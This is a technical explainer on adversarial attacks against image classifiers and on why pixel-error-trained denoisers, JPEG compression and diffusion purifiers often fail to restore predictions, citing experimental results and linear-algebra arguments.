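# Why image denoising fails to reverse adversarial perturbations: reconstruction error and the preservation of predictions

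## What does it mean to reverse an adversarial perturbation?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows how a network computes its label can make it return a wrong one by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is an adversarial image, and the pixel-by-pixel change is the adversarial perturbation.

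An adversarial perturbation looks like faint noise, so an obvious remedy is to denoise the image before classifying it. But a denoiser can bring the image measurably closer to the original without correcting the wrong label. Its estimate of the perturbation can also be nearly right, pixel for pixel, and still lack the perturbation's effect on the classifier.

### The attack

Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation, and x' = x + δ the adversarial image. The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score, written F(x). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition, under which x' is adversarial if it is close to x by some distance measure and the classifier labels it incorrectly. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack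 must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞, which the attacker must keep at or below a limit ε. Papers tend to state ε in steps of 1/255, because an ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that such images discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Real attacks go somewhat higher. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, used limits from 1 to 16 steps. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible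 Adversarial Image Perturbations*, went up to just under 40 steps for one attack, which is large for a change meant to be imperceptible. The attacker also clips the result so that every value stays between 0 and 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. *NAPPure* (2025) treats a different problem, attacks that blur the image, warp it or cover part of it with a patch.

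Two attacks recur in the experiments. Both use the gradient of the classifier's loss L, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the true label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of their study, takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the image back within the limit whenever a step overshoots:

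xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Here Π projects the perturbed image back onto the allowed set, and FGSM is roughly PGD with a single step. In both methods δ depends on the classifier, because a different network would have a different gradient.

### Conventional denoising

Ordinary image noise does not depend on any classifier. *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2016) starts from the textbook model, in which a noisy image is a clean image plus random values from a Gaussian distribution. The task is to recover the clean image.

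The older tools for this are filters. A median or averaging filter replaces each pixel with the median or mean of its neighbourhood. A bilateral filter, which *Fragile by Design* (2025) counts among the traditional ways of cleaning adversarial images, smooths fine noise but preserves important structures such as edges. JPEG compression also works as a crude denoiser because it discards fine detail. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, sort the many defences of this type by whether they clean the pixels, the image's frequencies, or the internal representation that a neural network computes from the image.

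The denoisers of most interest here are neural networks trained on pairs of pictures, one noisy and one clean. For Gaussian noise such pairs cost almost nothing, since anyone can add random values to a good photograph. To turn the method into a defence, researchers replace the noisy pictures with adversarial ones and train a network D so that D(x') comes out close to x. "Close" nearly always means one of two losses, averaged over the training pairs:

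absolute error: ‖D(x') − x‖₁, the sum of the absolute pixel differences

squared error: ‖D(x') − x‖₂², the sum of their squares

Squared error penalises one large mistake more than many small ones with the same total, while absolute error penalises them equally. Zhang and colleagues train on squared error, and Liao and colleagues and Gong and colleagues train on absolute error. Both are reconstruction errors, and a network trained on either one alone is a pixel-guided denoiser. (Liao and colleagues abbreviate this to PGD, which is also the name of the attack.) The classifier affects training only through x', and neither loss depends on whether it labels the denoised image correctly.

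The residual, r = D(x') − x, is the denoiser's error. Zhang and colleagues instead use "residual" for the noise itself, which their network predicts and then subtracts from the picture. If a network outputs the noise rather than the clean picture, its error is (x' − D(x')) − δ = −r. This has the same size as r and the opposite sign, so the loss is the same.

### Two things that "reversing" can mean

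Someone who runs a classifier F wants to recover its prediction for the original image x. The denoised version of the adversarial image x', written D(x'), can have any number of flaws as long as F(D(x')) equals F(x).

An investigator who finds an adversarial image after an attack wants to recover the perturbation itself. Gong and colleagues formalised this task, which they call reverse engineering of deceptions, and built a class-discriminative denoiser for it. They hope to learn the attacker's aim from the perturbation, including the image's true class and the region on which the attack worked. For that purpose, the estimated perturbation should produce the same wrong label as the real one when added to the clean image.

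One denoiser supplies both answers, and a line of algebra ties them together. Put D(x') = x + r. The perturbation estimate is whatever the denoiser removed:

x' − D(x') = (x + δ) − (x + r) = δ − r

Adding this estimate to the clean image gives

x + (δ − r) = x' − r

The denoiser's error r is therefore added to the clean image x in one estimate and subtracted from the adversarial image x' in the other. Restoring the prediction requires that adding r to x leave the classifier's prediction unchanged, and recovering a working perturbation requires the same when r is subtracted from x'. Both estimates lie exactly ‖r‖ from their targets in pixel space, so only the classifier, not reconstruction error, can be used to tell which goal a denoiser meets.

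Gong and colleagues therefore count labels. Over a test set of N image pairs, prediction alignment is

benign alignment = (number of pairs with F(x + r) = F(x)) / N

adversarial alignment = (number of pairs with F(x' − r) = F(x')) / N

Benign alignment differs from accuracy because it compares the classifier's prediction on the denoised image with its prediction on the clean image. If the classifier gives both the same wrong label, they still count as aligned. Adversarial alignment requires the true clean image, which is available to a researcher with a test set but not to an investigator in the field. Adding the perturbation estimate to the denoised image instead doesn't help, because D(x') + (x' − D(x')) equals x' however bad the denoiser is. Both measures also mean little when the attack failed, because if F(x') already equals F(x), a denoiser that returns its input unchanged passes both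 tests.

A simplified case shows how a denoiser can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose the denoiser removes the same fraction q of the perturbation everywhere. The denoised image is then x + (1 − q)δ and the estimated adversarial image is x + qδ, both on the straight line from x to x'. Suppose the label changes only once along that line, a tenth of the way from x. The denoiser must then remove more than 90% of the perturbation to restore the prediction, but an estimate containing just over 10% of it reproduces the attack. If the label instead changes eight tenths of the way from x, removing just over 20% restores the prediction, but the estimate must contain more than 80% to reproduce the attack. When q is exactly one half, the two images are identical and the classifier cannot give them different labels, so this kind of denoiser must remove more than half of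 the perturbation to meet both conditions. Real residuals also contain errors in directions other than δ, and the classifier may be sensitive to those as well.

Gong and colleagues also took adversarial images made with PGD and attacked them a second time, again with PGD, now steering towards the true class. This is hardly a practical defence, since it requires knowing the true class and guessing the attacker's limit, but they gave themselves the true class, the attacked classifier and the limit to see how well it could do. It restored predictions very well but did poorly at estimating the perturbation. Benign alignment was between 82.6% and 99.8%, depending on the number of steps and the size limit, while adversarial alignment never rose above 7.2% and was lowest, at 4.8%, in the setting with the best benign score. The identity explains this difference. If the second attack adds c to x',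 the "perturbation estimate" is −c, and nothing in the procedure makes −c resemble δ. Reconstruction error also grew, with the average distance to the clean image rising from 20.60 before the second attack to between 22.67 and 27.63 after it.

### Whether the attacker knows about the denoiser

The results on denoisers depend heavily on a detail of the test that is easy to miss. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the attacker's knowledge among the headings of its taxonomy of attacks, and for a denoiser the piece of knowledge that matters is whether the attacker takes D into account. A defence-unaware attack looks for a δ that raises the loss of the classifier alone. A defence-aware or adaptive attack looks for a δ that raises the loss of the whole chain:

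defence-unaware: maximise L(x + δ, y)

defence-aware: maximise L(D(x + δ), y)

both within the limit ε. The literature has several names for the weaker attacker, among them "oblivious", "zero-knowledge", "grey-box" and "non-adaptive". The term "white-box" does not settle the question. Liao and colleagues report white-box results, but their attacker has full access to the classifier and ignores the denoiser, and a footnote in their paper concedes that "oblivious" would be the proper word.

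The stronger attack is often easy to mount. If D is an ordinary neural network, the attacker runs PGD through the denoiser and classifier as if they were one model. If D contains a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attacker uses the real step in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues note that for denoising steps this approximation can often be the identity function. If D involves random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws.

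A defence can perform much worse when the attacker knows about it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 4/255. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests lightweight defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression in place, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. The sample was only 60 pages, but the confidence intervals (28.3 to 51.7 and 1.7 to 16.7) do not overlap.

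Both kinds of test are still used. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) attacks its purifier and classifier together, with 200 PGD steps at ε = 8/255 and gradients averaged over 20 random draws. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) computes its attacks on a fixed classifier, without differentiating through the purifier, and then purifies the attacked images. Gong and colleagues rely mostly on defence-unaware attacks and add one defence-aware test at 20/255.

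The weaker test, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, provides very little evidence of security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and sees no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That verdict is right for anyone deciding whether to deploy a denoiser, but too harsh for the narrower question of whether a denoiser can undo an existing perturbation computed against the classifier alone. The defence-unaware test is the right one for that question, and a denoiser that fails it has failed under the easiest conditions it will face.

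## How much of a perturbation must a denoiser remove before the prediction recovers?

Removing four fifths of an adversarial perturbation can leave a standard image classifier wrong almost as often as before. Niu and colleagues showed this in 2020 using the exact perturbation δ, which a real defender would not have. They deleted part of δ, added the rest to the clean image and measured the classifier's accuracy.

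### Deleting part of a known perturbation

The test used 10,000 images drawn at random from the validation set of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The target was ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network that labels about 79% of the clean images correctly. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with perturbation limits ε of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The deletion changes only the perturbation δ and leaves the original image intact. This makes the test easier than real denoising, where the denoiser has to estimate which part of the image is perturbation and damages the image when the estimate is wrong.

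In the simplest version, Niu and colleagues deleted a random 30% to 80% of the perturbation in pixel space. Accuracy under the full FGSM attack at ε = 8/255 was 11%. Deleting half of the perturbation barely changed it, and deleting 80% raised it only to 17%. At ε = 1/255 the same deletion helped more, but accuracy was still nearly 30 points lower than on clean images.

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so a random fifth of an 8/255 perturbation amounts to an average change of 1.6/255 across the picture. In Niu and colleagues' tests without a defense, intact FGSM attacks of about that size left accuracy at 16.4% (for 1/255) and 11.0% (for 2/255). The 17% is therefore roughly what a weaker attack would have left. The percentage removed is a poor guide to recovery because the classifier responds to what remains, and ResNet-152 tolerates very little. By extrapolation, if average size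 is what counts, a denoiser facing the 8/255 attack would have to remove 97.5% of it just to match the case that still fell nearly 30 points short.

A perturbation's average size does not fully explain its effect on accuracy, though. When Niu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to clean images, it had no obvious effect on accuracy at any ratio they tried. What remains of an attack still does damage because it changes the image in directions chosen to alter the prediction. Deleting the perturbation in whole patches did not help at all, and they concluded that perturbations are redundant, with half of one being as effective as the whole.

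PGD is the stronger attack when its perturbations are intact, but they lost their effect more readily than FGSM's when partly deleted. Niu and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's larger distortions, which leave more behind when the same proportion is removed.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*. They randomly deleted parts of perturbations aimed at VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For most attacks, they had to delete at least 60% of the perturbation before accuracy improved much. The Carlini–Wagner attack lost its effect with less deleted, because it searches for a perturbation barely large enough to change the label.

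### Choosing which part to delete

Random deletion treats all parts of a perturbation alike, whereas most filters are designed to remove fine detail. To test the filters' strategy, Niu and colleagues split each perturbation with a discrete wavelet transform, which divides an image into four bands of equal size. The LL band is a half-resolution average that contains the coarse shapes, and the LH, HL and HH bands contain horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

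Deleting any single band barely restored accuracy against PGD. Without LL, accuracy was 2% at ε = 8/255 and 18% at 1/255. Deleting any one detail band left it at 2% or lower at every limit. Keeping only LL was not enough either. Accuracy recovered only when LL, LH and HL were deleted together, leaving HH alone. It then reached 70% at 8/255 and 72% at 1/255.

Deleting three quarters of the wavelet coefficients, chosen by band, brought accuracy to 70% under PGD, while deleting 80% of the perturbation at random brought it to 17% under FGSM. The attacks differ, but Niu and colleagues report similar band results for FGSM. Their result supports the claim that diagonal detail alone is not enough for the attack to work, perhaps because it contains little of the perturbation. This claim is narrower than their inference that a defence should work on coarse and fine frequencies at once.

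More recent work also finds that attacks mostly alter fine detail, but removing that detail can reduce accuracy. *Trans-defense* (2025) locates most of the perturbation in the high-frequency wavelet bands and warns that dropping them would reduce accuracy on clean images, since the classifier uses them too. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by blurring whole adversarial images, including the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with convolutional networks and 20-step PGD at 8/255, accuracy rose to a peak of around 40% as the filter let more detail through, then fell to zero. With the heaviest blur, accuracy was about the same on attacked and clean images, so the filter had removed the attack's effect, but it had also removed detail that the classifier needed.

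Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. A gap of 10 to 20 points between clean and attacked images was already present at low frequencies. A blur that defeats an attack on a convolutional network may therefore fail to protect a transformer. Niu and colleagues had found low frequencies dangerous for a convolutional network as well, but the two groups may disagree partly because they define the bands differently. Niu and colleagues' LL band keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, which includes much of what Chen and colleagues would call the middle range.

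Niu and colleagues also removed perturbations in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as feature maps and decodes them back into an image. They encoded the clean and attacked images and set part of the difference between the two sets of feature maps to zero. With PGD, removing a quarter of the difference had essentially no effect on accuracy, and removing 75% brought it to about 48%. With FGSM at 2/255, removing 80% raised accuracy by 25.9 points. The autoencoder was designed to reconstruct images, not classify them, so these results are weak evidence about denoisers that work with the classifier's own features.

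### JPEG and other conventional defences

Real defences do not have access to δ, so they must process the whole adversarial image. Niu and colleagues compared several on 1,000 ImageNet images. Feature distillation is a version of JPEG adapted to neural networks. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. NRP purifies images with a network trained in a perceptual feature space, and adversarial training trains the classifier itself on attacked images.

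| Defence | Clean | FGSM, 1/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 16.4% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 59.9% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 27.1% |
| Feature distillation | 75.1% | 57.4% | 18.7% | 61.8% | 19.6% |
| Pixel deflection | 74.9% | 49.4% | 12.9% | 51.1% | 7.1% |
| Wavelet denoising and super-resolution | 74.2% | 44.9% | 22.4% | 43.8% | 7.1% |
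| NRP | 74.1% | 50.5% | 55.1% | 51.6% | 21.2% |
| Niu and colleagues' adaptive compression | 70.0% | 63.4% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial training | 45.4% | 45.3% | 43.8% | 45.3% | 44.8% |

JPEG, the crudest method in the table, beats most of the more elaborate ones. It recovers most of the lost accuracy at 1/255 and much less at 8/255. It also works better against PGD than against FGSM, which is consistent with the deletion experiment. One entry looks odd, because NRP scores 55.1% against FGSM at 8/255 but only 27.7% at 4/255.

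Niu and colleagues call these attacks white-box, a term that again leaves open whether the attacker knew about the defence. They name ResNet-152 as the target and describe an attacker with full access to their own defence only in a separate test. The figures in the table are therefore almost certainly defence-unaware. (In the deletion experiments the question does not arise, because there is no defence for the attacker to know about.)

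Their adaptive compression did well in the separate test, but the result is not conclusive. After 50 PGD steps, the attack succeeded on 3.3% of images, against 3% for the adversarially trained classifier. However, each attack targeted a randomly chosen label, so it counted as a failure if the classifier gave a different wrong label. At ε = 4/255, after 100 steps, accuracy was 58.7% with the compression and 39.7% with adversarial training. The compression network also pushes many of its internal values towards −1 or 1, the flat ends of a tanh function, where gradients nearly vanish, so a gradient attack can fail even if the defence is not robust.

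Their network was trained only on absolute pixel error, using 400 ImageNet images, and still reached 53.7% accuracy against PGD at 8/255. Unlike an ordinary denoiser, it compresses the high-frequency features to a sixth of their channels and downsamples the low-frequency ones. Removing the high-frequency compression lowered accuracy by 10.7 to 23.5 points, depending on ε. A network trained only on pixel error can therefore still be a useful defence if its architecture makes it hard for the perturbation to get through.

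Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, tested compression on two newer classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Most of their results come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, on which both models label over 99% of clean images correctly. They varied the JPEG quality setting, where a lower number means that more of the image is thrown away, and attacked with ten steps of iterated FGSM at 8/255 without taking the compression into account:

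| JPEG quality | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.8% | 15.3% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 75 | 99.7% | 82.4% | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 15.9% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 92.5% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 restores most of ResNet-50's accuracy but almost none of the transformer's, which requires quality 10. JPEG discards fine detail first, so this is consistent with the finding that attacks on transformers also use coarser frequencies. The scores are high largely because the task is easy. On 1,000 images from the full ImageNet set, Räber and colleagues saw the same trends, but with lower accuracy overall and a larger loss of accuracy on clean images.

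They also tried two neural compression methods, ELIC and HiFiC, which learn what to discard. On the transformer, under defence-unaware PGD at 8/255, ELIC scored 97.1% and HiFiC 98.4%, against 64.6% for JPEG at quality 25. When the attacker computed gradients through the compression, the scores fell to 23.0%, 10.0% and 3.7% respectively. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes an earlier example of this pattern, in which Guo and colleagues recommended JPEG as a very effective defence and Shin and Song then bypassed it entirely with a differentiable version.

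Compression can even make a classifier more vulnerable if it comes before the attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares FGSM attacks on ordinary and JPEG-compressed CIFAR-100 images at similar pixel distortion. A ResNet-18 classifier kept 23.4% accuracy on the ordinary images and 8.5% on the compressed ones.

### Two denoisers trained on pixel error

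In 2017, Liao and colleagues trained two neural networks to remove adversarial perturbations by minimising pixel error, an approach that none of the experiments above tested. The networks were meant to protect Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier.

The training set contained 210,000 adversarial images, made by applying seven attack configurations to each of 30,000 ImageNet training images, 30 per class. The attacks were FGSM and iterated FGSM, computed against Inception v3, two other classifiers and combinations of the three, with ε drawn at random from 1/255 to 16/255. The test sets were made from 10,000 validation images, using FGSM and its four-step version at ε = 4/255 and 16/255. One test set contained attacks computed on Inception v3. The other contained attacks computed on Inception v4, which was not used in training, and transferred to Inception v3.

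The first denoiser was a convolutional autoencoder. Its encoder halves the image's resolution four times, and its decoder rebuilds the full picture from the resulting small feature maps, which retain little fine detail. The second was a U-net, which adds lateral connections that carry the encoder's feature maps at each resolution to the decoder. The U-net's task is also easier because it predicts the perturbation rather than the whole picture, much as Zhang and colleagues' network predicts Gaussian noise.

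Each cell below gives the average pixel distance to the clean image, followed by Inception v3's accuracy.

| Denoiser | Clean images | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | Transferred attack, 4/255 | Transferred attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0; 76.7% | 0.0177; 14.5% | 0.0437; 14.4% | 0.0176; 61.2% | 0.0451; 41.0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360; 58.3% | 0.0359; 51.4% | 0.0360; 36.7% | 0.0360; 55.9% | 0.0369; 48.8% |
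| U-net | 0.0150; 75.3% | 0.0140; 20.0% | 0.0164; 13.8% | 0.0140; 67.5% | 0.0181; 55.7% |

Against the 16/255 attack on Inception v3, the U-net cut the pixel distance to the clean image by 62%, but accuracy ended slightly lower than with no denoiser. The autoencoder cut the distance by only 18%, yet accuracy rose to 36.7%. At 4/255, the autoencoder doubled the distance but raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%, while the U-net reduced the distance and reached only 20.0% accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two by training loss would have picked the U-net, which does worse against these attacks.

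The autoencoder's error is almost the same whether the input is clean or attacked, which suggests that most of it is detail lost in the bottleneck. That loss probably destroys much of the perturbation too, as heavy JPEG compression does, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 18.4 points. A larger pixel error is therefore not good for accuracy in general. With attacks only at 16/255, the autoencoder would be more accurate overall than the U-net only if more than about 43% of incoming images were adversarial. The two networks differ in both their connections and their output, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the reversal.

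The U-net's results provide cleaner evidence because the architecture stays fixed. On clean images, its average error is 0.0150 and the classifier is right 75.3% of the time. On images attacked at 4/255, its error is slightly smaller, 0.0140, but the classifier is right only 20.0% of the time. The size of the error therefore doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Liao and colleagues traced the failure to the classifier's layers, which progressively amplify what is left of the perturbation. The U-net did far better when they trained it on the classifier's outputs, so the network itself was not too weak for the job.

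Against transferred attacks, lower pixel error goes with higher accuracy, as expected. The U-net has the lower error, and its accuracy at 16/255 is 55.7%, compared with 48.8% for the autoencoder. Reconstruction error is thus a reasonable guide when the perturbation was computed for a different classifier, but misleading when it was computed for the classifier under attack. Even the attacks on Inception v3 are the easier version of the second case, because they don't take the denoiser into account.

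### When the image moves further away and the prediction recovers

Current purifiers built on diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it step by step, can also make the picture worse and the prediction better, as the autoencoder did at 4/255. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and measured the attacked images' distance from the originals before and after purification. With a standard diffusion model, the average distance (the square root of the squared error) rose from 1.077 to 3.641. Accuracy was still 71.9% when the attacker could not foresee the purifier's random noise. It fell to 23.7% when Liu and Wei fixed the noise and let the attacker compute gradients through that exact purifier.

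Their explanation separates two parts of the denoiser's error:

D(x') − x = (D(x) − x) + (D(x') − D(x))

The first part is the change the purifier makes to a clean image. This change can be large but harmless, as long as the classifier still labels the result correctly. The second part is the perturbation that remains after purification. Reconstruction error measures only the sum of the two, so it can be high even when the purifier shrinks the second part, which is the one that matters for the prediction.

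Liu and Wei measured how far purification shrinks small random changes to the input, and compared this with accuracy under the attack with fixed noise. By adding and removing more noise, they could make the same diffusion model shrink changes further:

| Share of a small change that remains | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1% |
| 42% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 8.6% |
| 23% | 23.7% |
| 20% | 35.3% |

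Shrinking the perturbation by almost half does not improve accuracy, and even after an 80% reduction, accuracy is far below the roughly 86% that the system achieves on clean images. The steep rise in accuracy at the largest reductions comes from the classifier. For each test image, Liu and Wei searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and found that the sizes of these perturbations cluster around a typical value. Accuracy therefore stays near zero until purification pushes the remaining perturbation below this threshold for a fair number of images, and then climbs quickly.

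The thresholds and the shrinkage alone predicted accuracy under attack fairly well. For three versions of the purifier, the predicted accuracies were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured accuracies were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The two larger predictions were too high, possibly because the shrinkage was measured on random changes, whereas an attacker can look for the directions that the purifier shrinks least.

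## Why does a small remaining error still change the prediction?

A classifier reacts strongly to changes in a few directions and hardly at all to changes in most others. So the effect of a denoiser's residual r depends on its direction as well as its length, but reconstruction error measures only the length.

### Pixel error and logit error

Write z(x) for the list of logits that the classifier computes from x, and J for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. J has one row per class and one column per pixel value. For a small residual,

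z(x + r) ≈ z(x) + Jr

The squared pixel error is r·r, while the squared change in the logits is

‖Jr‖² = r·(JᵀJ)r

A singular value decomposition of J makes the two easy to compare. It provides perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in pixel space, each of length 1, along with a sensitivity σᵢ for each direction:

r·r = Σ (vᵢ·r)²

r·(JᵀJ)r = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ·r)²

Squared pixel error weights every direction equally, but the squared change in the logits weights direction i by σᵢ². If the classifier is 100 times more sensitive in one direction than in another, an error in the first direction changes the logits as much as an error 100 times as long in the second. One residual can therefore have a smaller pixel error than another and still change the logits more.

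Most directions have no first-order effect on the logits. An ImageNet classifier that takes 224 × 224 colour images has 150,528 inputs but only 1,000 logits, so J can have at most 1,000 sensitivities above zero. In the other dimensions, of which there are at least 149,528, a small residual changes no logit to first order. *Neural Expansion* (2026) describes a similar concentration one layer before the logits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, typically only 10 to 15 sensitivities were clearly above zero.

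Gradient attacks find the sensitive directions automatically. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Jᵀg, where g is its gradient with respect to the logits. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives that an attack taking a small step of size c along this gradient changes the logits by c·JJᵀg. The attack's component along vᵢ is proportional to σᵢ, and the classifier multiplies that component by σᵢ again. FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of this gradient, which spreads some of the perturbation into other directions.

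The label changes only when another class overtakes the predicted one. If y is the class predicted for x, and Jₖ is the row of J for class k, then to first order the residual changes the label when, for some k,

(Jₖ − J_y)·r > z_y(x) − zₖ(x)

The right-hand side is the margin, the predicted class's lead over class k. A residual that raises every logit equally increases ‖Jr‖ without affecting any margin, so even logit error is an imperfect measure of whether the prediction changes. It is still a much better measure than pixel error because it excludes pixel changes that don't affect the logits.

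### An illustration with two denoisers

The following example uses invented numbers. A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of the score w·x, where w has length 1. The clean image has 150,528 values and a score of 1. The attack δ has length 4 and points in the opposite direction to w, so δ = −4w. It lowers the score to −3, which changes the predicted class. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack changes every value by the same amount, each one moves by about 2.6/255.

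Denoiser A removes 60% of the attack, leaving r = −1.6w. Denoiser B removes the whole component along w but leaves a random error of length 4. That error's component along w is typically about 4/√150,528, or 0.01.

| | Squared pixel error | Shift in score | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 16 | −4 | −3 | Wrong |
| Denoiser A | 2.56 | −1.6 | −0.6 | Wrong |
| Denoiser B | 16 | about ±0.01 | about 1 | Right |

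By pixel error, Denoiser A has removed 84% of the problem and Denoiser B has achieved nothing. Yet only B restores the label.

B's error is harmless because its effects on the score almost cancel. Suppose all the entries of w have the same size, 1/388. The attack then moves each pixel value by about 0.01, which lowers the score by about 0.000027. All 150,528 contributions have the same sign, so together they lower the score by 4. A random error of the same length makes contributions of similar size, but about half are positive and half negative, so they almost cancel.

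An extra term in the training loss can reverse the ranking:

r·r + λ(w·r)²

For this classifier, J is the row w, so the extra term is the squared change in the score. All of A's error lies along w, so its loss is 2.56(1 + λ). B's loss stays at almost exactly 16. The two losses are equal when λ is about 5.25, and B's is lower above that.

Adding either perturbation estimate, δ − r, to the clean image reproduces the wrong label. B's estimate differs from δ by a vector as long as δ itself, but it gives a score of about −3, the same as the real attack. A's estimate is 0.6δ and gives −1.4. A fails only the benign test, while B passes both tests despite having more than six times A's squared error.

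The example is too easy in one respect, because a linear classifier has the same w for every image and a denoiser could learn to delete that one direction. In a deep network, the sensitive directions change with the image, although images share some of them. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built perturbations from generalised singular vectors of hidden layers' Jacobians. A single perturbation computed from only 64 images could change the label on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

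### Random and adversarial directions

The factor of 388 between a random direction and the worst one comes from the number of pixels, and it also applies approximately to some nonlinear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, took r* to be the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label. They then drew a random subspace S with m of the d dimensions of pixel space and looked for the shortest perturbation within S that changes the label, r*_S. With m = d, the attacker can use any direction. With m = 1, the direction is random and only the length can vary. Their result is

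‖r*_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the decision boundary runs along w. Within S, the best direction is the projection of w onto S, and a random projection keeps on average m/d of a vector's squared length. A perturbation in that direction changes the score only √(m/d) times as much per unit length as one along w, so it has to be √(d/m) times as long to reach the boundary. In the two-denoiser example, the boundary is at distance 1, so a random error would typically have to be about 388 long to reach it, which is 97 times the length of Denoiser B's error.

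For nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the boundary between each pair of classes is smooth and nearly flat. They define its curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at the tightest point. Let rₖ be the shortest perturbation that takes the image across its boundary with class k. The condition, which must hold for every class whose boundary is reasonably close, is

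κ · ‖rₖ‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where ζ₂ is never below 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. The result then holds with high probability over the choice of subspace, up to constants that are fairly tight for m of 250 or more and loose for m = 1.

The condition is also hardest to meet at m = 1, the case of purely random noise. With 150,528 pixel values, the ball's radius must be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues could not easily estimate κ in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The curvature in one set of slices was low enough to meet the condition at m = d/1,000, which is still about 150 dimensions for an image of this size.

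They tested the formula on 1,000 images per network, with m as small as d/100. The table shows how many times longer than ‖r*‖ the perturbation had to be to change the prediction, for a small network on CIFAR-10 and for VGG-19 on ImageNet.

| Share of dimensions available (m/d) | Predicted | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
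| 1/64 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.4 |

The agreement is close, but the full factor of √d for a single random direction is extrapolated from these tests. It is safer to claim only that random errors do much less harm, which fits Niu and colleagues' finding that Gaussian noise had no obvious effect on accuracy.

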